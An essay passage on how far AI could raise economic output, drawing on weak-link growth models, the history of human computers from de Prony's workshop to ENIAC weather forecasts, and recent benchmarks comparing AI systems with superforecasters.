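In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford model the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them essential. In their model, production is limited by its weakest links because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, so even unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of the others.

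*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation to do.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They cite a review of earlier research that put the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, their share would have grown as they got cheaper.

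All this evidence comes from machines that could not do most of a lawyer's or chemist's thinking. A machine that can take over whole projects might replace other inputs more easily than a spreadsheet does. The 0.3 figure is probably a reasonable starting point for AI, but it was not measured on AI.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI made a set of tasks unlimited overnight. If those tasks now account for a fraction *s* of total income, output is multiplied by

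[1/(1 − *s*)]ᵉ, where *e* = *σ*/(1 − *σ*)

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy. Unlimited cognitive labour would then raise output by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would multiply it by 3.4 at 0.75.

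These figures assume that nothing else changes, including where people work. In the equal-weights example, suppose people do all the work at first, with half of them thinking and the other half doing everything else. Unlimited machine thinking then doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5. If the thinkers move to the other jobs and do them equally well, the amount of other work, *N*, also doubles, and output is four times as high. Retraining that many people would take years, but the calculation shows how much the ceiling depends on what displaced workers do next. Jones and Tonetti allow for such moves in their full model, where growth still speeds up slowly and explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

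They find some support for this picture in the past. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never spread to new tasks, the United States would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth (growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) it had by 2023. The figure is shaky because they asked a ChatGPT research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". It also drops to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

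If they are roughly right, most of the benefit of automation comes from automating a wider range of work. Making an AI system even better at mathematics would add less to the economy than teaching it to rewire an old house or look after a patient with dementia at night, two of the jobs they expect people to keep for decades.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that economists and AI researchers disagree in large part because economists take weak links far more seriously. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), agrees with much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come considerably earlier than Jones does.

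### Genius on demand

The discussion so far has treated thinking as a single good that a firm can buy by the unit. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge worker. In the model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, and geniuses create new knowledge at a cost that rises with its distance from what people already know. The paper then examines what happens when AI starts to do the work of geniuses.

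In the short run, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest advantage over AI. In the long run, if AI becomes almost as efficient as a human genius, routine workers may lose all their work, because they often apply an old answer to a new question that it only roughly fits. A tax adviser, for example, might apply last year's ruling to a slightly different case. If working out the new case properly costs very little, nobody needs to pay for the approximation.

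In this model, AI can change who does which job by making genius cheap, without having to think of anything a human genius could not. However, the short-run result would not hold if AI were as good at unfamiliar questions as at familiar ones.

Firms may also have trouble using so much talent. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports a warning from Agrawal and Gans that the supply of genius-level AI may exceed demand in the short run. An AI's proposal can look convincing and then fail because of poor data, bad governance or the way people behave, so firms have to run pilots and audits before adopting it. A supermarket chain might receive a thousand plans for reorganising its deliveries in a morning but be able to test only a few each month. Kelly's point about experiments therefore applies to business as well as to science.

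### Researchers who think a thousand times faster

Yudkowsky accepts that returns diminish. He guessed that thinking a thousand times faster would speed up AI research only 50-fold. In his reply for MIRI, he still counted this in his favour, because Chollet had claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If that were true, faster thinking would make almost no difference. A 50-fold speed-up would mean fifty years of research in one year, compared with the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects for biology.

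At an elasticity of 0.5, the production function is the same as the speed-up formula applied earlier to Yudkowsky's guesses, so thinking again needs a weight of about 98%. That leaves computers a weight of at most 2%, so making them a thousand times faster could speed up research by only about 2%. This is within Yudkowsky's guess for that case, "at most a factor of 5", but it is hard to believe of a field that spends so much on computers. An elasticity of 1 fits both guesses better. A weight of 0.57 on thinking gives the factor of 50, and a weight of 0.23 on computers gives the factor of 5.

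He seems to believe that thinking can replace computing power fairly well. His reason is that the fast researchers would choose less ambitious experiments, which use less computing power and finish sooner. That is often possible in AI research, where a team can test an idea on a small model first. But a cancer researcher who ran smaller and shorter trials would usually get less reliable answers. Yudkowsky's concession therefore supports a rapid change in AI research much better than it supports one in medicine.

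### Copies of workers and unwritten know-how

The economist Noah Smith takes seriously Chollet's claim that individual human intelligence is already close to a ceiling. In a 2026 post on his newsletter, Noahpinion, he argues that AI could transform production even if the claim is true.

Smith's first reason is that people can copy AI. The supply of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, and each person takes about twenty years to raise and educate. A company that wants more machine thinking can build another data centre with part of this year's income. He compares this to discovering how to manufacture new land in any city. Skilled thinking used to exist only in people's heads, but with AI it becomes physical capital, like lorries or looms.

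Robots would extend this to manual work, and Smith thinks recent progress in batteries will help. The computer controlling a robot doesn't have to be inside it, so a data centre the size of a football field could direct a robot the size of an ant. In the production function, Smith expects both *C* and *N* to grow, which would remove the ceiling. But the extension to manual work has hardly begun. Smith notes that AI reached mathematicians before truck drivers, and that American long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago.

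The other reason is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but cannot write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does this, even at Zeiss, because each employee knows different tricks and may not notice using them. He thinks China would otherwise have stolen the method by now. After four decades of small improvements, China has a similar advantage in refining rare earths, which are metals that are difficult to separate.

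Smith suggests that a rival refinery could install sensors throughout its plant and give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do. AI would look for patterns in the data and suggest small changes, and the refinery would keep the ones that worked and repeat the process. The AI would need to follow far more measurements at once than a good engineer can, but it would not need to be cleverer. In the comparison between geniuses and societies, Grace said AI systems would lack unwritten know-how, among other things, and Smith's proposal is a way for them to acquire it.

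This method would rediscover knowledge more than copy it, because the rival's sensors would record its own workers, who don't know the Chinese tricks, and Zeiss is unlikely to let anyone record its staff. Each suggested change would also need a trial run, and computer monitoring doesn't make chemicals react faster. Still, even a modest gain in speed could be valuable. If the refinery took eight years to reach the level that China reached in forty, it would be learning five times as fast, the improvement Smith asks us to imagine for every production process. He expects weaker firms to catch up with the leaders and prices to fall, but warns that firms may invest less in new methods if rivals can match them so quickly.

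Smith also suggests that AI might use laws of nature too complex for any person to understand. That would be a new capability, but neither of his arguments about production depends on it.

### How large an economic change can be

Even if AI's effects are only economic, they could be large. Jones notes that American growth has been about 2% a year for 150 years, a rate at which output doubles every 35 years. In the equal-weights case with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited cognitive labour can at most double output, so AI could add up to 35 years of ordinary growth. If robots also made the other inputs ten times as plentiful, the tenfold rise in output would equal about 116 years of growth. In the most pessimistic case above, unlimited cognitive labour adds a little under a fifth to output, which equals less than nine years of growth. How dramatic any of these gains would feel depends on whether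 they arrive over five years or fifty.

Smith's comparison with the industrial revolution is useful. The first spinning machines made yarn, which people had made by hand for thousands of years. By the grades of novelty used earlier, the machine-made yarn was new only in cost. It still destroyed the livelihoods of hand spinners, drew families into factory towns and gave ordinary people more clothes than their grandparents had owned. AI could likewise change how most people live without producing any ideas beyond human reach.

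## What the history of human computers shows

Calculation is a closer comparison with AI than spinning is, because it is mental work. Organised groups of people did it for about two centuries before machines took over most of it, and until the mid-twentieth century "computer" usually meant a person. If a large enough fall in the cost of thinking can produce a change in kind, we should find one in this history.

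### Halley's comet and de Prony's workshop

The astronomer Edmond Halley realised that Jupiter and Saturn pull the comet now named after him off its path, but he never found a simple formula for the effect. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut later devised a model that people could solve only with a great deal of arithmetic. According to Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, Clairaut recruited the astronomer Jérôme Lalande and Reine Lepaute, a clockmaker's wife, in the summer of 1758. The three of them calculated at a table in the Luxembourg Palace for nearly five months. (Grier gives the finishing date as November 1757, which must be a slip for 1758.)

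They predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun on 13 April 1759 and were off by 31 days. One person working alone at the same pace would have finished about six months after the comet had gone. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert dismissed the work as "more laborious than deep".

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony took on a far larger job when the revolutionary government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to go with its decimal units. *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* records an 1824 speech in which he recalled that he could not have finished in his lifetime by the old methods. Then he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way, by dividing the labour among three groups.

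| Group | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 4 or 5 | Chose the formulas and calculated a few fundamental numbers |
| Planners | 7 or 8 | Turned the formulas into starting numbers for each sheet |
| Calculators | 70 to 80 | Filled in the rest by addition and subtraction |

The calculators needed only addition and subtraction because they used the method of differences. For example, the gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. To find the next cube, a calculator adds 6 to 24 to get 30, adds 30 to 61 to get 91, and adds 91 to 125 to get 216. Logarithms don't follow such an exact pattern, but over a short stretch they come close enough for the method to work. The planners wrote the top line of each sheet, and the calculators filled in the other 99 lines.

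The finished tables contained about 2.3 million numbers, counting the columns of differences, and at least 99% of them came from this routine. The workshop did every calculation twice as a check, for a total of about 4.6 million additions and subtractions. De Prony said each calculator did 900 to 1,000 a day. At that rate, one person would have needed about 16 years, and 75 people about 65 working days. The job actually took much longer. De Prony said it took less than two years and Grier says nearly six, so either the pace or the number of staff must often have been lower than de Prony reported.

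Making calculation easier soon changed how people used it. When a minister asked for a shorter, portable version of the tables, de Prony had his staff recalculate everything from scratch, twice, in nine days. If they had copied the numbers from the big tables instead, finding the copying errors would have taken months.

De Prony also noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the calculators with "the most limited intelligence". The workshop did work that none of these calculators understood, which fits the collective-brain account. But it could do this only because a dozen others had thought carefully about how to arrange the work. The group's skill gave it little power over what happened to the tables. The government's paper money collapsed, the printing stopped, and nobody ever published the tables in full.

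### Babbage's step from people to machines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that if people could do this work reliably without understanding it, a machine could do it too. He designed the Difference Engine to carry out the additions with gears, but never completed a full version. Grier reports that Babbage claimed the machine would have cut de Prony's staff from 96 to 12, about the size of the top two groups together.

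Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, thinks Babbage's move to a machine deserves less attention than the work of the planners who broke difficult mathematics into simple steps. The steps were so simple that it no longer mattered whether a person or a set of gears carried them out.

Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators, shows how machines changed such work. In the eighteenth century, its computers worked at home. One person calculated the Moon's positions for a month, an "anti-computer" repeated the calculation, and a "comparer" checked the two results against each other. This method missed any mistake that both calculations contained, for example because both people followed the same faulty instructions. Copies of one AI model that check each other's work have the same limitation.

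The Almanac's office began using calculating machines around 1930, under the astronomer L. J. Comrie. Until then, Comrie wrote, getting one set of lunar tables had meant telling a Mr Doaken to "Do the Moon Transit" and collecting the printer's copy four or five months later. With machines, six or seven people shared the job and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing tasks for the machines and their operators now made up 20 or 30 per cent of the total work.

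Mechanical calculation took time to become cheaper. Comrie estimated that one set of lunar tables would cost £607 with a leased punched-card machine, against £500 by the old method, because staff would have to punch 12 million figures onto 300,000 cards. Later the new methods became at least 20% cheaper. Daston quotes the motto "First organize, then mechanize" from Georges Bolle, who brought similar machines into a French railway company.

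### Relief work and war

During the First World War, about sixty human computers processed ballistics data at the US Army's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland, and ten more in Washington produced range tables, which gunners used to aim. Many of the people who became computers during the war were college-educated women.

The largest American group of human computers, the Mathematical Tables Project, began in 1938 to give unemployed people work. It had to use labour-intensive methods so that it could hire as many people as possible, and most of them knew little arithmetic. *Human computers, the labourious history of computing*, an essay by the art collective RYBN, gives the project's peak size as 450 computers. According to Grier, the project produced 28 volumes of tables and attracted the interest of physicists such as Hans Bethe.

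The mathematician Gertrude Blanch planned this group's work and devised methods with built-in checks, much like those in bookkeeping. Differences can provide such a check. If someone writes 65 instead of 64 in the list of cubes, the last row of gaps changes from 6, 6, 6, 6 to 7, 3, 9, 5. A supervisor can tell there is an error without redoing the calculation.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had a computing group called T-5. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked there, later described a trial in which each woman did only one operation on a desk calculator, such as cubing a number, and passed a card to the next. The women matched the speed the laboratory expected from its new IBM machines, but they got tired, whereas the machines could run three shifts a day.

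In 1948 von Neumann compared the Mathematical Tables Project with ENIAC, an electronic computer the US Army had acquired for ballistics. RYBN reports that the test problem needed 29,856 additions, 15,315 multiplications and 1,243 divisions, which ENIAC could do in nine hours. Split equally among 450 people, that is about 103 operations each, so a full-sized project might have finished the same day if the steps could have been divided that way. The machine was already much cheaper, but a large office could still have matched its speed on some problems.

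### How many people it would take to forecast the weather

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson worked out how to forecast weather by calculation while driving an ambulance in France during the First World War. His method divides the atmosphere into columns, records the pressure and wind in each, and uses physics to calculate how neighbouring columns will affect one another over the next few hours. The results become the starting point for calculating the few hours after that.

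Richardson calculated a weather forecast by hand for 20 May 1910. He predicted that the pressure would change by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal air pressure, but the actual pressure hardly changed. Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, attributes the error to inadequate starting data and says that forecasters still use essentially the same method.

In 1922 Richardson imagined a "forecast-factory", a theatre full of human computers, each responsible for a small part of the map. The European Meteorological Society's *Richardson's Fantastic Forecast Factory* describes a coordinator who shines a red light on people getting ahead and a blue light on those falling behind. Richardson estimated that 32 people could calculate two points as fast as the weather changed, and he multiplied 32 by 2,000 columns to get 64,000 people for the whole globe.

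Later writers found this figure too low.

| Estimate | Reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson, 1922 | 2,000 columns × 32 people | 64,000 |
| Sydney Chapman, 1965 | Richardson counted only a quarter of the squares | 256,000 |
| Lynch, keeping pace with the weather | 12,800 squares make 6,400 pairs, × 32 people | 204,800 |
| Lynch, five times as fast as the weather | 204,800 × 5 | 1,024,000 |

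Lynch corrects Chapman because Richardson's team of 32 handled squares in pairs, one for pressure and one for wind. He suspects that Richardson had only the northern hemisphere in mind. The hemisphere would need 3,200 pairs, and leaving out 1,200 in the tropics, where the weather is steadier, gives exactly 2,000. The last row matters most in practice, since a forecast that only keeps pace with the weather arrives too late to be useful.

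Even the figure of a million is uncertain. Richardson assumed that experienced staff would work ten times as fast as he had, and he did not account for the further speed they would gain by specialising. He wrote that his trial took "the best part of six weeks", but his figures imply 960 hours of work, which is 40 days of working around the clock. Lynch thinks he more likely spent about ten hours a week on it for two years.

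The factory would also have needed shorter time steps, and therefore many more people. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) explains that the full equations also describe fast waves that hardly affect the weather, and that the calculation breaks down unless its time steps are short enough to follow them. These waves travel at about 300 metres a second, so they cross one of Richardson's 200-kilometre squares in about 11 minutes. Replacing his three-hour steps with 11-minute ones would have multiplied the staff by about 16, to over three million people, just to keep pace with the weather.

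The forecast factory was possible in principle, because each person in it would have done ordinary arithmetic, but no country tried to build one. A government that hired the 64,000 people in 1922 would have got forecasts as wrong as Richardson's, because nobody yet understood why his trial forecast had failed.

### From ENIAC to a laptop

In March 1950, five meteorologists went to Aberdeen to try a simpler method on ENIAC. They worked for 33 days and nights with a machine that typically broke down every few hours. Charney, Fjörtoft and von Neumann (1950) reported in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* that a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, so they were "just able to keep pace with the weather". Much of that time was spent sorting and printing punched cards, and they thought a practised team could cut it to 12 hours. Their four forecasts used about 100,000 cards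 and a million multiplications and divisions.

The four ENIAC forecasts were of mixed quality. Charney and his colleagues called one "uniformly poor" and were fairly pleased with parts of the others. Lynch reran them with better data and compared them with a forecast of no change. They were clearly better in only one case when judged by the average size of the errors, but in three when judged by a score for the gradients that matter to meteorologists.

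*The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, a page by the American weather agency NOAA, greatly overstates what ENIAC did when it says that this one machine could replace Richardson's 64,000 computers. Its forecasts covered part of the northern hemisphere, at a single height, with grid points up to 736 kilometres apart. The meteorologist Jule Charney had also found a way to remove the fast waves from the equation, which allowed time steps of up to three hours.

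We can estimate how many people could have done ENIAC's work. Von Neumann thought its calculations would have taken one human computer five years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 10,000 hours for a million multiplications and divisions, or 36 seconds each, which is believable for someone with a desk calculator. One forecast would take 2,500 hours, so finishing it in a day would have required about 104 people working at any given time. With three shifts, that is a staff of a little over 300, fewer than the Mathematical Tables Project had employed.

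| Machine | Time for the same one-day forecast | People needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1950 | 24 hours | About 100 |
| Von Neumann's own computer, about 1952 | 5 minutes | About 30,000 |
| Lynch's laptop, by 2008 | 0.03 seconds | No number would be enough |

The equation stayed essentially the same from 1950 to 2008. In 1950 a computer forecast was new only in cost, because an organisation that had recently existed could probably have produced it by hand. Two years later, matching the computer would have taken as many people as live in a small city. By 2008, no group could have matched the laptop at any price, because a person takes longer to do one multiplication than the laptop took to produce the whole forecast. So when a result is needed by a deadline, a fall in cost can create a new capability without any new idea.

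### What each view can claim

Supporters of the scale view can point out that machines took over a process that people had already organised, and followed instructions that planners had worked out before the machines existed. The machines also gained no power of their own. ENIAC could produce a forecast only if people set its switches and carried its cards from one device to another, and any advantage from its work went to the army that owned it. Ships, guns and weather services became more effective, which made their owners more powerful.

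Supporters of the new-capabilities view can reply that cheap calculation has many uses that people never attempted by hand. Nobody employed people to simulate the airflow around a hundred possible wings to choose the best one. Codebreaking is an even clearer case. An American encryption standard of the 1970s used keys of 56 binary digits, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. If eight billion people each tested one key a day, they would need almost 25,000 years to try them all. In 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found such a key in less than three days.

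These abilities are new only in practice, since patient people could have followed the same steps. But that distinction matters little to someone whose messages an opponent can now read. The history therefore supports the scale view of where these abilities came from, but it gives no reason to expect that an ability will be modest because it came from making intellectual work cheaper.

This history also gives some support to the idea that better thinking matters more than additional thinking. Charney's simplification made the ENIAC forecasts possible, whereas solving Richardson's equations in steps short enough to work would have required three million extra calculators. Clairaut's model and the method of differences were similar improvements. But human mathematicians made each of these improvements with human methods.

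### What became of the computers' jobs

Calculating machines did not reduce the number of human computers at first. Daston suggests they may even have increased it, because cheaper calculation found new uses and the machines needed operators. But they changed who did the work. The Almanac had relied on retired staff, clergymen and teachers who worked at home for good pay. Comrie's machines were too expensive to leave the office, so he replaced the home workers with young unmarried women on lower wages.

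The new jobs were also hard. Bolle thought a punched-card operator could work no more than six and a half hours a day, and only for 14 days in a row each month, because the work needed constant attention. Operating the machines was probably also a worse route to a career than human computing had been. Edwin Dunkin started as a computer at the Royal Observatory in 1838, aged 17, and later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

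Electronic computers ended the occupation much more quickly. Most of the wartime groups broke up after 1945. Two of the largest that remained, at the US Bureau of Standards and the Institute for Numerical Analysis, finished electronic machines around 1950. Grier writes that their human computers took other jobs, such as operating the new machines or checking programs by calculating the results by hand. Veterans of the Mathematical Tables Project edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which sold well for nearly 35 years.

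Historians can trace these people most easily because they stayed close to science. Grier does not count how many found such work or compare what they earned before and after. Some human computers did move into planning and programming, but we can't tell from his account whether that was usual.

### When the machine also chooses the method

The main objection to using this history as a guide to AI is that human computers and the machines that replaced them followed procedures that other people had chosen. Ada Lovelace, who wrote a program for one of Babbage's designs in the 1840s, said the machine could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* recounts that in 1951 Alan Turing accepted this for ordinary programs but not for computers in general, because a computer could also run a model of a brain. Current AI systems often choose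 their own methods, including in research.

Babbage's engine would have replaced the calculators in de Prony's workshop but not the planners or mathematicians. When machines did take over calculation, planning became the bottleneck, so displaced people could move into it. A system that also plans would take over the work those people moved into. The history of computing therefore doesn't show that people will always find new work at a higher level.

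Some human computers also chose their methods, so the contrast is only partial. Mr Doaken received a goal and returned a finished table, much as an AI agent does today. Mechanisation replaced his judgement with more than a hundred sets of written instructions, which a supervisor could read and correct. AI moves the work back towards Doaken's arrangement, where the person who sets the task may not know how the worker did it.

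People may also call work mechanical only because a machine now does it. In the eighteenth century, people took a child's skill at mental arithmetic as a sign of mathematical genius. By the late nineteenth century, according to Daston, such talents belonged in vaudeville acts. Someone who says that AI does only the routine part of research should be able to say in advance which parts are routine. Otherwise, they can call any task routine once AI does it, and no evidence could disprove the claim.

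If a machine does choose the method, how much people can rely on it depends largely on whether they can check the result. A navigator could compare Doaken's tables with the Moon without knowing how he had calculated them. A drug company that asks an AI system to design a treatment has to wait for the trial to find out whether it works.

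## Whether AI outperforms trained people at forecasting and persuasion

Anyone can check a forecast after the event without knowing how it was made, so forecasting is a useful way to compare people with AI systems that choose their own methods. Forecasting is also much less like Go than mathematics is, because nobody can practise on the same election repeatedly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expected AI to do little better than skilled people at forecasting and persuasion.

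### Two predictions from April 2025

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

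Both predictions rest on irreducible error, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as unavoidable because the events themselves involve randomness. They think this error is large in both fields and that people are already close to the limit it sets. If they are right, a machine could be far better than people at chess, where chance plays no part, but hardly better at predicting an election.

The predictions matter to the wider dispute because planning ahead and influencing people are two of Bostrom's six superpowers. If AI stops improving at about the level of the best human teams, it will make good forecasts cheaper and more plentiful, as the scale view expects. If it far surpasses those teams, two prominent sceptics were wrong to think that performance in these fields could barely exceed the human level.

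Neither prediction has a date, and "meaningfully" could exclude a small lead or a fairly large one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem. They are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience or poor calibration. (Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

### How much of a forecast's error is chance

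The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The term (*f* − *p*)² comes from the forecaster's error and is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, while *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't depend on the forecast. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a forecaster says 80%. The forecaster's expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster's would be 0.21, which is less than 5% better. If most political questions were like this, even a superintelligence could hardly improve on a good human forecaster.

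However, the "true chance" in this formula depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of the candidates who look like this one have a 90% chance and the other half have a 50% chance, and the local newspapers show which kind each candidate is. A forecaster who hasn't read them can do no better than say 70% every time, with an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who has read them can say 90% or 50% for each candidate, which lowers the expected score to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, so better searching removes almost a fifth of the error that looked irreducible.

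AI systems are very good at this kind of searching. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. The forecaster estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A human team could hire an Amharic speaker, but probably wouldn't do so for one question out of fifty.

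Some people are much better at forecasting than others, so the average person is well below the best possible performance. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments. They could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This result doesn't show how much better than superforecasters it is possible to be.

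### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Nobody knows the true chance of most events, so researchers can only compare forecasters with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, a benchmark with two kinds of question. Dataset questions come automatically from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast.

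Superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI model in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the model had 0.101, where lower is better.

By July 2026 the gap between AI and superforecasters had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above them on market questions. The superforecasters remained slightly ahead overall. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, put their score at 69.3 on an index where higher is better and said its own model came fourth with 67.7.

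The institute calls the best systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the *p*-value was 0.41. Roughly, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would finish at least this far ahead by chance 41% of the time. The test therefore found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

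The human score is also old, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It estimates how they would have done on newer questions by adjusting for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, as a commenter on a forum copy pointed out. In this respect the comparison favours people, because a crowd's median should usually beat most of its members, by the averaging formula in the discussion of groups.

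### Professional forecasters and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professionals answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same months. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake the combined forecast of its ordinary users by April and its professionals by mid-2027.

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April. Ten professionals and 173 automated forecasters, or bots, took part, and both groups were given 99 of the same questions. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. In the table, a score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals won.

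| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals in the first four tournaments, then almost caught up in the next one. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on questions with numerical answers, though these groups were too small for firm conclusions.

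Individual professionals did much better than individual bots, and nine of the ten beat every bot. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because the added bots were weaker forecasters.

These questions covered many subjects besides geopolitics. Typical ones were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The tournament is therefore good evidence about forecasting in general, but it tests the prediction about elections and wars only indirectly.

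Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup, in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. Metaculus's forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. According to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, the questions included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

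With hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions, the winner of a Cup has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Telling the Future compares the Cup to exhibition matches. But luck is a less likely explanation for three of the top five places than for one, and the three places are consistent with the narrowing gap in the tournament.

### Cheap forecasts and large profits

Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market.

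A profit like this doesn't mean that his AI was 55,000 times better than anyone else at forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that a person may need hours to find one badly priced market, and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week. One such developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his gains, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Forecasters who made a fortune also get more attention than those who lost their money.

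Alexander's own trial shows how much the price of a forecast has fallen. He asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. For $8, it gave a 7% chance within five minutes, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Alexander says a team of human superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The similar estimates don't prove that any of them is right, but if the AI systems are about as accurate as human superforecasters, individuals can now afford forecasts that only large institutions could buy before.

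### Copied prices, old baselines and short horizons

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters to governments and businesses, disputes the claim that AI matches them. It has a commercial interest in rejecting that claim, as Preseen and FutureSearch do in supporting it, but several of Good Judgment's objections are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) points out that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI with a score superforecasters set in 2024. Those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The Metaculus tournament doesn't rely on an old baseline, but it combines separate forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much discussion would have added.

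Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that mostly repeats the price will look like an excellent forecaster, because prices are usually good forecasts.

Copying also affects how to interpret the human score. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. By 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after the analysis allowed for how many might do so by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Neither has therefore shown that it knows more than the market on these questions, and their parity there is little evidence of how well either forecasts independently.

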